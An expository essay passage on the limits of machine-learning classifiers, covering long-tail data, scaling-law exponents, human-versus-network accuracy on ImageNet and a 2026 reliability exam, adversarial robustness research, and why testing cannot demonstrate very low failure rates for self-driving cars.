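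Experiments support the theory. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that removing memorised examples from the training sets of several image benchmarks, including ImageNet, significantly lowered accuracy. They also found that removing one unusual picture from the training set could make the network much worse at classifying a similar-looking, unusual picture in the test set. Some privacy-protecting training methods prevent a network from memorising individual labels, and in one comparison that Feldman cites, such a method lowered accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8 to 82.7 percent. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), accepts the evidence from images and language but considers it unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets.

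Memorisation may also help with cases that were not in the sample. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's theory and argues that a network can combine rare features it has memorised separately. If so, the network could correctly classify some combinations it has never seen, and the missing mass would overstate its errors.

### What the worst-case theorems imply

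A lower bound from learning theory on the number of examples a learner needs seems to confirm this view. The bound depends on the VC dimension (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), which is the largest number of inputs to which a type of classifier can assign every possible combination of labels. If the VC dimension is V, then for some distribution of inputs any learner needs on the order of V/ε examples to be reasonably sure of an error rate below ε, even with perfect labels. The proof uses a distribution with a long tail, in which one common input has nearly all the probability and the rest is spread thinly over V − 1 rare inputs with arbitrary labels. The label of one input gives no information about the label of another, so the learner has to see most of the rare inputs. For a VC dimension of a million and an error rate of one in a billion, the bound is 10¹⁵ examples,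 up to a constant factor.

The bound shows that no learning method can guarantee an error rate of one in a billion on every possible distribution from far fewer examples. But it does not show that photographs or road scenes are close to the worst case, and the success of neural networks suggests that they are not. Feldman cites an experiment in which networks fitted over 90 percent of ImageNet's training labels even after researchers had replaced them all with random ones. For models that flexible, worst-case theory gives no useful guarantee from 1.28 million images, yet they classify most new photographs correctly. Hutter's memorising program is a more extreme case because its VC dimension is infinite. No sample size is enough for all distributions, but on any one distribution its error still falls towards zero as the sample grows.

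David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, published in 1996, shows that all learners do equally well on inputs outside the training set when their accuracy is averaged over every possible way of labelling the inputs. With two classes, that average is 50%, because for every labelling that makes a prediction correct, another agrees with all the training data but makes the prediction wrong. Data alone therefore never determines the label of an unseen input. A learner also needs an assumption, such as that similar pictures usually have the same label.

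That is a real constraint, but it does not mean all learners are equally good in practice. The theorem gives a world in which labels are random noise the same weight as one in which cats look like other cats. In the actual world, the assumption about similarity usually works, but it fails when a resemblance is misleading. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

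One reply to the whole argument from rarity is that a learner can also get its assumptions from other data. Billions of web pictures probably include some of yellow raincoats, so a person wearing one is not new to a network pretrained on those pictures, even if the driving data contains none. The gains on pictures from a wider range of cultures in the Google DeepMind study are an example of this effect.

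Shared structure also helps. Hutter's program has to learn every kind separately, whereas real scenes are made of parts that recur. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) analyses artificial data built from parts according to hidden rules. The error stays high until the sample is large enough to reveal the rules, then drops steeply because the rules also cover combinations the network has never seen. It is uncertain how far this applies to roads. In Koopman's stop-sign example, every part is familiar, but the right response depends on how the parts are combined.

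### Mobileye's argument from signal and noise

Rare cases may be even harder to learn than their rarity suggests. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that common cases interfere with learning the rare ones. They criticize end-to-end learning, in which a single network turns camera images into driving decisions, and end by referring readers to Mobileye's own method for avoiding the problem. They are the chief technology officer and chief executive of Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the essay includes the full derivation for readers to check.

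The derivation uses a small network and artificial data. Nine examples in ten are of one common type with two equally correct answers, and the recorded label is one of the two at random. In driving, this would be a situation where changing lanes and staying put are both fine but the recording shows only what one driver did. The remaining tenth consists of many rare examples, each with a single correct label, and their frequencies fall as rank to the power −β. The network learns by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters slightly after each example to reduce the error on that example. The argument has four steps:

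1. A rare example with probability p appears about pT times in T training steps. Its label is always the same, so the adjustments add up to a signal proportional to pT.
2. The common examples push the same parameters back and forth at random. Like the distance covered in a random walk, this noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, to about √(T/d), where d is the number of input features.
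3. The network learns the rare example only when the signal is at least as large as the noise, which requires about 1/(d·p²) steps. An example that is ten times rarer therefore needs 100 times as much training.
4. To get the error down to ε, the network must learn examples far enough down the tail that the rest have a total probability of ε. Putting their frequency into step 3 gives T ∝ ε^(−2β/(β − 1)).

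If β is 2, the required data grows as the inverse fourth power of the error, and if β is 1.25, as the inverse tenth power. Hutter's memorising program, which has no noise to deal with, needs only the square root of these multiples:

| How frequency falls with rank | Extra data for a tenfold cut in error, memorising program | The same, Mobileye's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1/rank² (β = 2) | 100 times | 10,000 times |
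| 1/rank^1.25 (β = 1.25) | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua attribute the result to "fundamental information-theoretic limits". That is too strong, because a program that stored the rare labels would need far fewer examples from the same data. The data contain the necessary information, and the additional examples are needed because of the training method.

Other training methods can do much better on rare classes. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) added about 10,000 new classes with five examples each to the standard set of handwritten digits, so that rare classes made up half the data. Plain gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam, the usual method for training language models, made progress on both halves. Giving rare classes more weight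 also helped plain gradient descent. These experiments do not directly test Mobileye's argument, because they measured how well networks fit their training data. The obstacle was also different, since rare classes were held back by the very small adjustments they produce rather than by noise from common ones. But the experiments do show that the training method strongly affects how slowly a network learns rare cases.

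The noise in the derivation also comes entirely from ambiguous common examples. This describes driving decisions fairly well, but it fits perception less well, because an object usually either is or is not a person. If the common examples have clear labels, they cause little further change in a network that has learned them, and most of the noise disappears. The requirements are then closer to those in the memorising program's column of the table, which are still very high.

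### The exponent from language models

As evidence that real systems learn this slowly, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite the "Chinchilla law", named after a language model from DeepMind. They write that error falls as the number of examples to a power below 0.1, and calculate that a hundredfold improvement would take 10²⁰ times as much data. The paper that introduced Chinchilla, by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gives a different figure:

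loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The exponent for data is 0.28, so cutting the last term a hundredfold takes about 14 million times as much data. That is still a large factor, but 10²⁰ is about seven trillion times larger.

The value 0.28 is uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fit was faulty, partly because the fitting procedure stopped too early. Another fit, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), gives 0.35, which would lower the requirement to about half a million times as much data.

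The figure below 0.1 probably comes from an earlier OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which reported an exponent of 0.095 for data. The paper's formula has no constant term, so all of the loss counts as reducible. When part of the loss is fixed, the total falls more slowly than the reducible part, and a formula without a constant term gives a smaller exponent. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.94, of which only 0.16 comes from limited data, so more text could lower the loss by at most 8 percent.

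Whichever exponent is right, it applies to a language model's loss rather than to classification error. That loss depends on the probability the model gives to the word that actually comes next. If that probability rises from 60 to 90 percent, the loss on that word falls from 0.51 to 0.11, even though the model's first choice was right both times. The Baidu study also found much larger exponents for ImageNet than for language. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponent for language from how quickly the links between words weaken with distance and how much a longer context helps to predict the next word. There is no obvious reason to expect road scenes to have the same statistics.

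The mathematics of the Mobileye model does not depend on the citation, but without the citation there is no evidence that real systems resemble the model's worst case. The corrected exponent of 0.28 is close to the 0.25 that the model predicts in a milder case, with β at 2, which the essay calls a moderate tail like natural language. The match may be a coincidence, since the model describes classification error and the corrected exponent describes loss.

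### Finding and making rare cases

All these calculations assume passive sampling, in which the learner sees cases in their natural proportions. A carmaker can instead search its fleet's recordings for rare scenes and train on them more often. In the Mobileye model, making a rare example ten times more common in the training data cuts the number of steps needed to learn it by a factor of 100. There is also a benefit with real driving data, though its size is unclear. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which adding rare scenarios improved a driving system more than adding randomly chosen ones.

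Targeted collection only works for kinds of cases that the fleet has encountered and that someone has recognised as rare. Even finding them may not be enough. Koopman cites a Wired report from March 2026 about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its robotaxis to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end learning makes unwanted behaviour hard to correct, because engineers cannot easily tell which examples would change it. School buses are common, so the failure is more a problem of training than of sampling.

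Simulation can produce rare events on demand. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) steered simulated highway traffic towards dangerous situations and corrected the statistics for this bias. This let them estimate the probability of a crash 2 to 20 times faster than by simulating ordinary traffic. Newer simulators use generative models to produce realistic video, which engineers can use as training data.

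Recent results with generated video are encouraging but modest. NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) reports that adding generated data improves detection of lanes and objects, especially in difficult scenarios, even when the real dataset is already large. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) found that many earlier comparisons had trained the networks that used generated data for twice as long as those that used only real data. When both trained equally long, the advantage nearly vanished. The study's method, which inserts objects into real scenes, still brought gains with generated samples making up less than 2 percent of the data.

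*M4World* (2026) deals with objects so rare that fewer than five recorded clips may show them. Its developers adapted a video generator to each object by training it on an equal mix of those few clips and ordinary driving footage. In a case study, generated clips of trucks hauling trees helped a detector find more such trucks, though the test included only 99 labelled examples. The generator was weak at reproducing details accurately. Across all kinds of objects, another AI model classified the generated object as the same one shown in the reference pictures 63 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for real footage.

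Better results on generated scenes may not make a car safer. A survey, *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), warns that generators can produce implausible dangers, and that the field has no standard way to measure how much of the long tail the generated data covers. The M4World study also needed a source for its five clips. Engineers can use a simulator to produce more examples of a rare case they have seen or imagined, but as Koopman put it in 2018, simulation "only tests things you have thought of". It doesn't help with the kinds of cases that make up the missing mass unless it produces them by accident or by recombining familiar parts.

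### Detecting what is new

A classifier might not need to recognise a new kind of scene if it could tell that the scene was new, because a car could then slow down or ask for help. In the 2018 post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman argued that the usual cycle of driving, failing and fixing might not work against a long tail of surprises, so vehicles would need a way to detect them.

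The simplest detectors rely on the classifier's own confidence, which is a poor guide to novelty. Confidence reflects how clearly an input falls on one side of the boundaries between known classes. A network trained only on cats and dogs may label a fox as a dog with high confidence, yet have low confidence on a blurred picture of an ordinary cat. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes the complaint about detection methods in general.

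Tests of novelty detectors can also mislead, because researchers often take the familiar pictures from one dataset and the new ones from another. A detector can then score well by using differences in resolution or style, even if it cannot tell that the objects are new. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) attributes an inflated gain in detection to this kind of cue.

Even a good detector would struggle because new kinds of scene are rare. Suppose 0.2 percent of scenes are new, and a detector catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of familiar scenes. Only about one alarm in 29 would be correct, and the car would stop or call for help far too often. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the new scenes. Even at the original threshold, one scene in every 5,000 would be new but missed by the detector, and the classifier would have to treat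 it as familiar.

In his 2026 essay, Koopman calls knowing when to ask for help "far from a solved problem", because learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. Robotaxi companies already use remote human assistants when the car recognises that it is unsure, for example about the colour of a traffic light. Koopman expects the companies to need these assistants for a long time, because people can often muddle through a situation they have never seen before.

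## Whether people succeed where classifiers fail

Comparing classifiers with people is one way to test these explanations against each other. If a person can reliably tell from a photograph alone that it shows a hammer, the photograph contains enough information to identify it, and a classifier that labels it a shovel has made an avoidable mistake. A person's long-run error, like a classifier's, cannot be below the Bayes error, so if people are reliable, the Bayes error must be low.

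When people succeed where a classifier fails, this can show that the input contains enough information, but when people fail too, the information may still be there, since a network can pick up details that people overlook. People also know a great deal about the world that a classifier has never had the chance to learn, such as what hammers are for. This doesn't change the conclusion about the Bayes error, which depends on what the input contains and assumes complete knowledge of how inputs relate to labels. But it does mean that matching people may take much more than extra photographs of hammers. The comparison isn't fair if people know something about the particular case, such as the web search that found the picture, because they then have a different input. People may also study a picture for minutes, while a car has a tenth of a second.

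### One person against one network

In 2014, three years after labelling CIFAR-10 by hand, Karpathy tried ImageNet. As Karpathy describes in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, he built a web page that showed 13 example pictures of each class, practised for a long time, and then labelled 1,500 test images with five guesses for each. He missed 5.1 percent. GoogLeNet, a network from that year's competition, missed 6.8 percent of the same images. Russakovsky and colleagues, whose paper on the competition includes this test, counted how often the two failed together:

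| | GoogLeNet right | GoogLeNet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy right | 1,352 | 72 |
| Karpathy wrong | 46 | 30 |

Karpathy was right about 72 of the 102 pictures that GoogLeNet missed, so most of those pictures probably contained enough information to identify the correct label. Luck explains some of the 72, because a person with five guesses will often be right about an ambiguous picture. But the two also made different kinds of mistakes. GoogLeNet had trouble with small objects, abstract images and photographs with filters, while Karpathy confused dog breeds and overlooked classes he didn't know existed.

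The human and the classifier failed on 30 of the same pictures, about six times as many as expected if their failures were unrelated. Some of these pictures may lack the information needed to classify them, but the sample also contained five wrong labels, which may explain some of the shared failures.

For years, researchers treated Karpathy's 5.1 percent as the human error rate on ImageNet. In early 2015 Microsoft reported a system with a 4.94 percent error rate, in a paper whose title claimed to surpass human-level performance. One man's score on 1,500 images has a standard error of almost 0.6 percentage points, so a lead of 0.16 points was little evidence that the system was more accurate. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* points out that nobody practises ImageNet classification seriously, so we do not know how well a talented person could do. It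 also notes that the test had no time limit and that the effort per image depended on the annotator's patience.

### Five trained people

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) ran a much more careful comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Three of the researchers first reviewed every prediction that 72 networks had made on about 40,000 images from ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and recorded all the valid labels. They wrote a 400-page guide to the classes and consulted a judge of dog competitions about difficult breeds. After a six-month break, these three researchers and two colleagues who had never seen the test images practised on 3,000 other images. All five then labelled 1,000 images from each test set over 28 days, and any valid label counted as correct.

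| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| Best network, pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Least accurate person | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Most accurate person | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| Best network, objects only | 95% | 89% |
| Most accurate person, objects only | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Overall scores on ImageNet no longer distinguish people from machines. In 2020 the margins of error of the best person and the best network already overlapped. EVA-02's score of 96.3 percent, measured with the same labels, falls between their scores.

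The scores on objects are better evidence that networks were making avoidable mistakes. Objects make up 590 of the 1,000 classes, so a human score of "over 99 percent" means at most about five mistakes in about 590 pictures, while the best network made around 30. People made most of their mistakes on animals, especially dog breeds, whereas the networks did about equally well on animals and objects. The pictures may be part of the difficulty with dogs. Shankar and colleagues trust the breed labels because the dogs' owners often wrote the descriptions on Flickr, but an owner knows the breed without looking at the photograph, which may not reveal it if the dog is a mixed breed.

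ImageNetV2 provides a second piece of evidence. If its pictures were harder because they contained less information, people should have lost accuracy on them too. All five stayed within one percentage point of their original scores, while the networks lost 5 to 8 points. Shankar and colleagues conclude that a classifier with the same accuracy on both sets must exist, since people are one. (Some networks also lost less than a point by Anzaku and colleagues' possibly more lenient labels.)

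The people had one advantage, because the test measured agreement with their own conventions. They wrote the labelling guide, and all five took part in a final review of the labels. It is less likely that memory of particular images explains their accuracy, because the most accurate person was one of the two newcomers.

These results support the view that classifiers still lack sufficient data and methods, but only for error rates down to about 1 percent. Five mistakes in 590 pictures are compatible with a true error rate between 0.3 and 2 percent. Even 0.3 percent is three million times one in a billion, and no test of this kind could show that people do better. The 68 "major" errors that Vasudevan and colleagues collected are also avoidable by the standard of human performance.

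### Right on one try and wrong on the next

A classifier's own answers can also show that an input contains enough information, if it answers the same question correctly on some tries and wrongly on others. AI models generate text partly at random, so researchers can ask them the same question repeatedly and count the correct answers. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google did this with 18 general-purpose models and 544 questions that most people find easy (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

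The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, and with four tries they solved every family at least once. Under the strict rule, they passed 85.8 percent of families on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4 percent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7 percent, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6 percent.

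Part of this drop is expected, because getting 16 answers in a row right is harder than getting one right. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8 percent of single tries. If its mistakes were spread at random, it would get all 16 answers right in only 70 percent of families (0.978¹⁶). It did so in 92.4 percent, so its mistakes cluster in a few families. In the families where it made mistakes, it got between four and five of the 16 answers wrong on average.

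A model that gets the same picture right on most tries has the information it needs to answer correctly. Choosing at random between answers never beats always giving the most probable one, so inconsistent answers add avoidable error unless they are equally likely to be right. A few correct answers are weaker evidence that the model has the information, because a model that guesses between three and four when counting mugs will be right half the time.

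A partial remedy is to ask the model the same question several times and take the most common answer. This corrects occasional errors on questions the model usually gets right, but it makes a wrong answer more likely on questions the model usually gets wrong.

When a model consistently succeeds on one variant of a question and fails on another, its success doesn't show that the picture it failed on contains the answer, because the two pictures are different inputs. The evidence for that comes from people. Four people answered each original question, and the researchers kept it only if at least three were right. But individually these people were less accurate than the best models, averaging 90.8 percent on a single attempt. If that average covers the questions that stayed in the exam, one of the four people was wrong on more than a third of them. Since no more than one person missed any of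 these questions, most of the mistakes were probably lapses of attention. People can therefore show that a picture contains the answer even when each of them is less reliable than the model.

Mistakes in visual perception made up 73 percent of the wrong answers. These included misjudging a position, direction or path (31 percent of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 percent), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Pictures accompany 316 of the 544 questions, so the models were wrong at least about twice as often on questions with pictures as on those without.

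Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. One possible reason is that a model first converts a picture into a set of numbers and then reasons about those. If the conversion drops the steam above a mug, later reasoning can't recover it, even though the steam is visible in the photograph. The remedy would then be better visual processing.

The exam is good evidence about the cause of the errors models made on it, but its scores do not estimate how often such models fail in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from mid-2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if a failure would look absurd to people. Choosing questions that people answer and machines miss guarantees a gap in people's favour, and someone could easily use dog photographs to build an exam that favours machines. The exam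 also tests general models on typed questions, and a pedestrian detector trained for one camera may have quite different weaknesses.

### Small changes that people do not notice

People and classifiers differ most when someone alters a picture on purpose. An adversarial example is an input that has been changed to make a classifier give the wrong answer, in a way that people hardly notice. Such changes rarely arise by accident, so a classifier can be easy to fool and still have a low error rate on ordinary pictures. Researchers have studied quantitatively whether the remaining error on adversarial examples is fundamental.

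On CIFAR-10, researchers usually allow each colour value in a picture to change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that it classifies correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run a standard collection of attack programs called AutoAttack and count the pictures that the classifier still gets right. A stronger attack might cause more errors, so the true robust accuracy may be lower.

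Ordinary training gives no protection. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that one network classified 94.78 percent of unaltered pictures correctly but had a robust accuracy of zero. The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures that contain harmful changes.

### Robustness takes more data

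Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, traced part of the difficulty to a shortage of examples. They studied an artificial task with two classes and d features per input. Each feature combines a weak signal about the class with noise, which is several times larger than the signal when d is large. They set the noise level so that a single training example is enough for 99 percent ordinary accuracy.

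A classifier that learns from one example gives each feature a weight that is mostly noise. On an ordinary input the effects of these random weights largely cancel out, and the many weak hints add up to the right answer. An attacker can shift every feature slightly in whichever direction its weight makes harmful, and those effects add up instead of cancelling. More examples average out the noise in the weights and leave the attacker less to exploit. To withstand shifts of size ε, the number of examples must grow as:

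examples needed ∝ ε² × √d

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 features, so √d is about 55. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do better on this task by more than roughly a factor of the logarithm of d, so the extra demand comes from the task itself.

But the number of examples needed depends heavily on the kind of data. In a second artificial task, every feature is either +1 or −1, like a picture in pure black and white. A classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer value removes any small change, and one example is enough again. This may explain why networks already resisted attacks on about 90 percent of handwritten digits, which are almost black and white.

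On CIFAR-10, the best network of the time had an ordinary accuracy of about 87 percent and a robust accuracy of 47 percent. It resisted attacks on nearly all its training pictures, so it could fit a robust rule, but that robustness often did not carry over to new pictures. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that the dataset might be too small.

Later results support them. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network on hundreds of millions of synthetic pictures in the style of CIFAR-10. It reached a robust accuracy of 73.71 percent, three points above the record they set out to beat. The two studies used different attacks, so the gain since 2018 is approximate, but it is too large to be explained by that difference. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues still described networks as far less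 robust than human vision.

### A plateau near 90 percent

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far scaling could raise robust accuracy. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality and fitted a formula much like the one for Chinchilla's loss. The fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90 percent, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. They estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time, compared with a little over 10²¹ operations for their record network.

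To find out what made up the missing 10 percent, the researchers looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures that their best network misclassified under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, classified the altered versions. The people averaged about 64 percent correct. Assuming they would have classified all the other pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole altered set would be 90.46 percent, close to the predicted plateau.

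Many of the altered pictures no longer matched their labels, but the test still counts only the original label as correct. The researchers called a picture valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. In 39 percent of the invalid ones, the change had produced a clear picture of some other class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest had become too unclear to classify.

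The close match between the two 90 percent figures is weaker evidence than it looks. Only three people were tested, all from the research team, and they never faced attacks designed against their own vision. Assuming that they would have been right on the other 7,371 pictures is generous, since Karpathy missed about 6 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. The set was also difficult before anyone altered it, because it includes all of the more than 600 pictures that the network gets wrong without an attack. The people's accuracy was about 25 percent lower on the altered pictures than on the originals, which implies that they missed over a tenth of the originals too, so roughly a third of their mistakes had nothing to do with the attacks.

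The count of invalid pictures is more useful, because it divides the network's error into two parts:

| Part of the 26.3 percent robust error | Share of all test pictures |
|---|---|
| Pictures that no longer show their class | 7.3% |
| Pictures that people could still recognise | 19.0% |

The first part is a fault of the test, and no classifier should be expected to remove it. The second part is more than twice as large and, by the standard of this comparison, avoidable. The benchmark therefore has a ceiling below 100 percent, but the best network was still well short of it. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's score only to 79.49 percent.

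### What robustness does to the Bayes error

Requiring a classifier to be robust can raise the lowest possible error, even when the sensor and the objects stay the same. In the earlier sensor example, averaging 36 readings per object reduced that error to about one in a billion. Suppose someone can shift the averaged reading by up to half the distance between a group's average and the dividing line. That distance effectively shrinks from six standard deviations to three, and the lowest possible error rises to 0.13 percent, more than a million times higher.

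Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, applied this idea to certified accuracy on real datasets. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures for which a mathematical proof shows that no allowed change can produce a wrong answer. A classifier that must give one answer for a whole neighbourhood of similar pictures in effect works with a blurred version of the data, in which the classes overlap more. Pictures near the border between two classes cause further losses because part of their neighbourhood lies on the other side. Zhang and Sun estimated that these effects limit certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 67.49 percent. The best certified accuracy rose from 53.89 percent in 2017 to 62.84 percent in 2023, which would leave less than five points to gain.

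The principle is sound, but the figure of 67.49 percent is less certain. It relies on estimates of how the classes overlap, and classifiers have already beaten some earlier estimates of the minimum possible error (the Bayes error). The limit also falls as the allowed change grows, so it can be meaningfully compared with Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71 percent only if both are for changes of the same size.

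### Static that looks like a cat

Networks may be so easy to fool because they accept far too many images as examples of each class. Salvatore and colleagues sampled from the set of all images that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90 percent confidence. They then measured the set's dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways its members can vary. Real photographs of one CIFAR-10 class vary in about 10 to 20 ways, depending on the measure. The images that a standard network confidently assigns to the same class vary in about 3,060 ways, out of a possible 3,072. Many of the images it confidently classifies as cats look like static to a person.

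A set that varies in almost every possible direction comes close to every point in the space of images, so a small step from a picture of a dog is enough to reach the network's "cat" region. In a simplified model, the average squared distance from a random image to such a set fell from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension rose from near zero to the maximum. The squared distance between two random images is about 512.

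The researchers found the same mismatch on full-sized ImageNet photographs and in CLIP, a network of the same kind as OpenCLIP, so it is not limited to small pictures or to networks trained on fixed classes. The set of images that CLIP matched to a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as the set it matched to "a photo of a bedroom".

If this explanation is right, networks with smaller sets should be harder to fool, and Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 networks of varying robustness. The correlation doesn't prove that the size of the set causes the weakness, since adversarial training might change both. But it fits the idea that the error is avoidable. Ordinary training photographs rarely include static, so networks don't learn from them that static is not a cat, while people reject it without being taught to. Even the most robust of the 18 networks had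 sets with far more dimensions than real photographs. The generated images began to match what people would recognise only for the few classes that came closest to the figure for humans.

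## Why testing cannot establish very low error rates

Even if better data and methods removed every avoidable mistake, and a classifier made a dangerous error only once in a billion hours, its makers would still have to demonstrate that rate before anyone could rely on it. Some complex software has been extremely reliable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites the telephone switches of the American Bell system, which reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. People knew this from years of service records for many switches, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a new system on the road has no such records.

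### The rule of three

Imagine n independent trials, each with the same probability p of failure. The chance that all of them succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. When np is 3, this chance is 5 percent. After n trials without a failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence:

failure rate ≤ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than this, a spotless test would have had less than a one in twenty chance of happening.

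If each trial is an hour of operation, showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no more than one in a billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once cuts this to about 340 years. Even 50 percent confidence would take a single copy about 79,000 years. One failure during the test raises the 95 percent requirement from 3 billion hours to 4.7 billion.

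A data centre can run a classifier on recorded images much faster than a car's camera would deliver them. But the recordings must still cover three billion hours of driving, and someone has to establish what each scene contained.

### The argument for ordinary software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli applied this reasoning to the programs that control aircraft and nuclear reactors. They considered a system allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight, or once in 10 billion hours. On average, a single copy would run for 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running at the same time would take 114 years to produce one failure.

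A requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini point out that at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years still has about a 10 percent chance of at least one failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

Engineers normally fix a program each time it fails, so they might hope to predict its final reliability from how quickly it improves. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. They extended each program's trend until it met the reliability requirement and calculated that the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program.

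Testing also brings diminishing returns. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, nearly twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining faults can cause failures extremely rarely. In data they cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Those systems were not trained on examples, so conventional software can also have many faults that rarely show up. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the count of failure-free hours has to start again after each fix. Retraining a network changes many of its parameters at once, so the hours an earlier version drove are weak evidence about the new one.

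Adding backup programs doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose three programs do the same job, each fails once in 100,000 hours, and the system fails only when two fail together. If they failed independently, that would happen about three times in 10 billion hours. But if some inputs are hard for all three, the true rate might be one in 10 million hours, over 300 times higher. Butler and Finelli note that even a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure, so it would not reveal the difference. Engineers have to test the whole system for as long as they would test a single program to establish how rarely the programs fail together.

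Systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives 1.3 years of testing for the same requirement. A limit on failures per use is even easier to verify. The strictest level of IEC 61508 allows a rarely used function one failure in 10,000 uses, and 30,000 representative trials without a failure would show that a function meets this limit. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. Reliability is harder to measure for a classifier that monitors the road ten times a second.

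### How many miles a car would have to drive

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, did the calculation for self-driving cars, with human drivers as the benchmark. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. At 25 miles an hour, that is one death in about 3.7 million hours, a rate some 270 times higher than one in a billion. Even so, the distances are very long:

| What the test should show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
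|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than this, if none occur in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 percent lower than people's | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row uses the rule of three. The last row assumes that the cars are 20 percent safer and gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If they were only 5 percent safer, detecting the difference in deaths would take 215 billion miles. The benchmark also changes over time. In 1994, the American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

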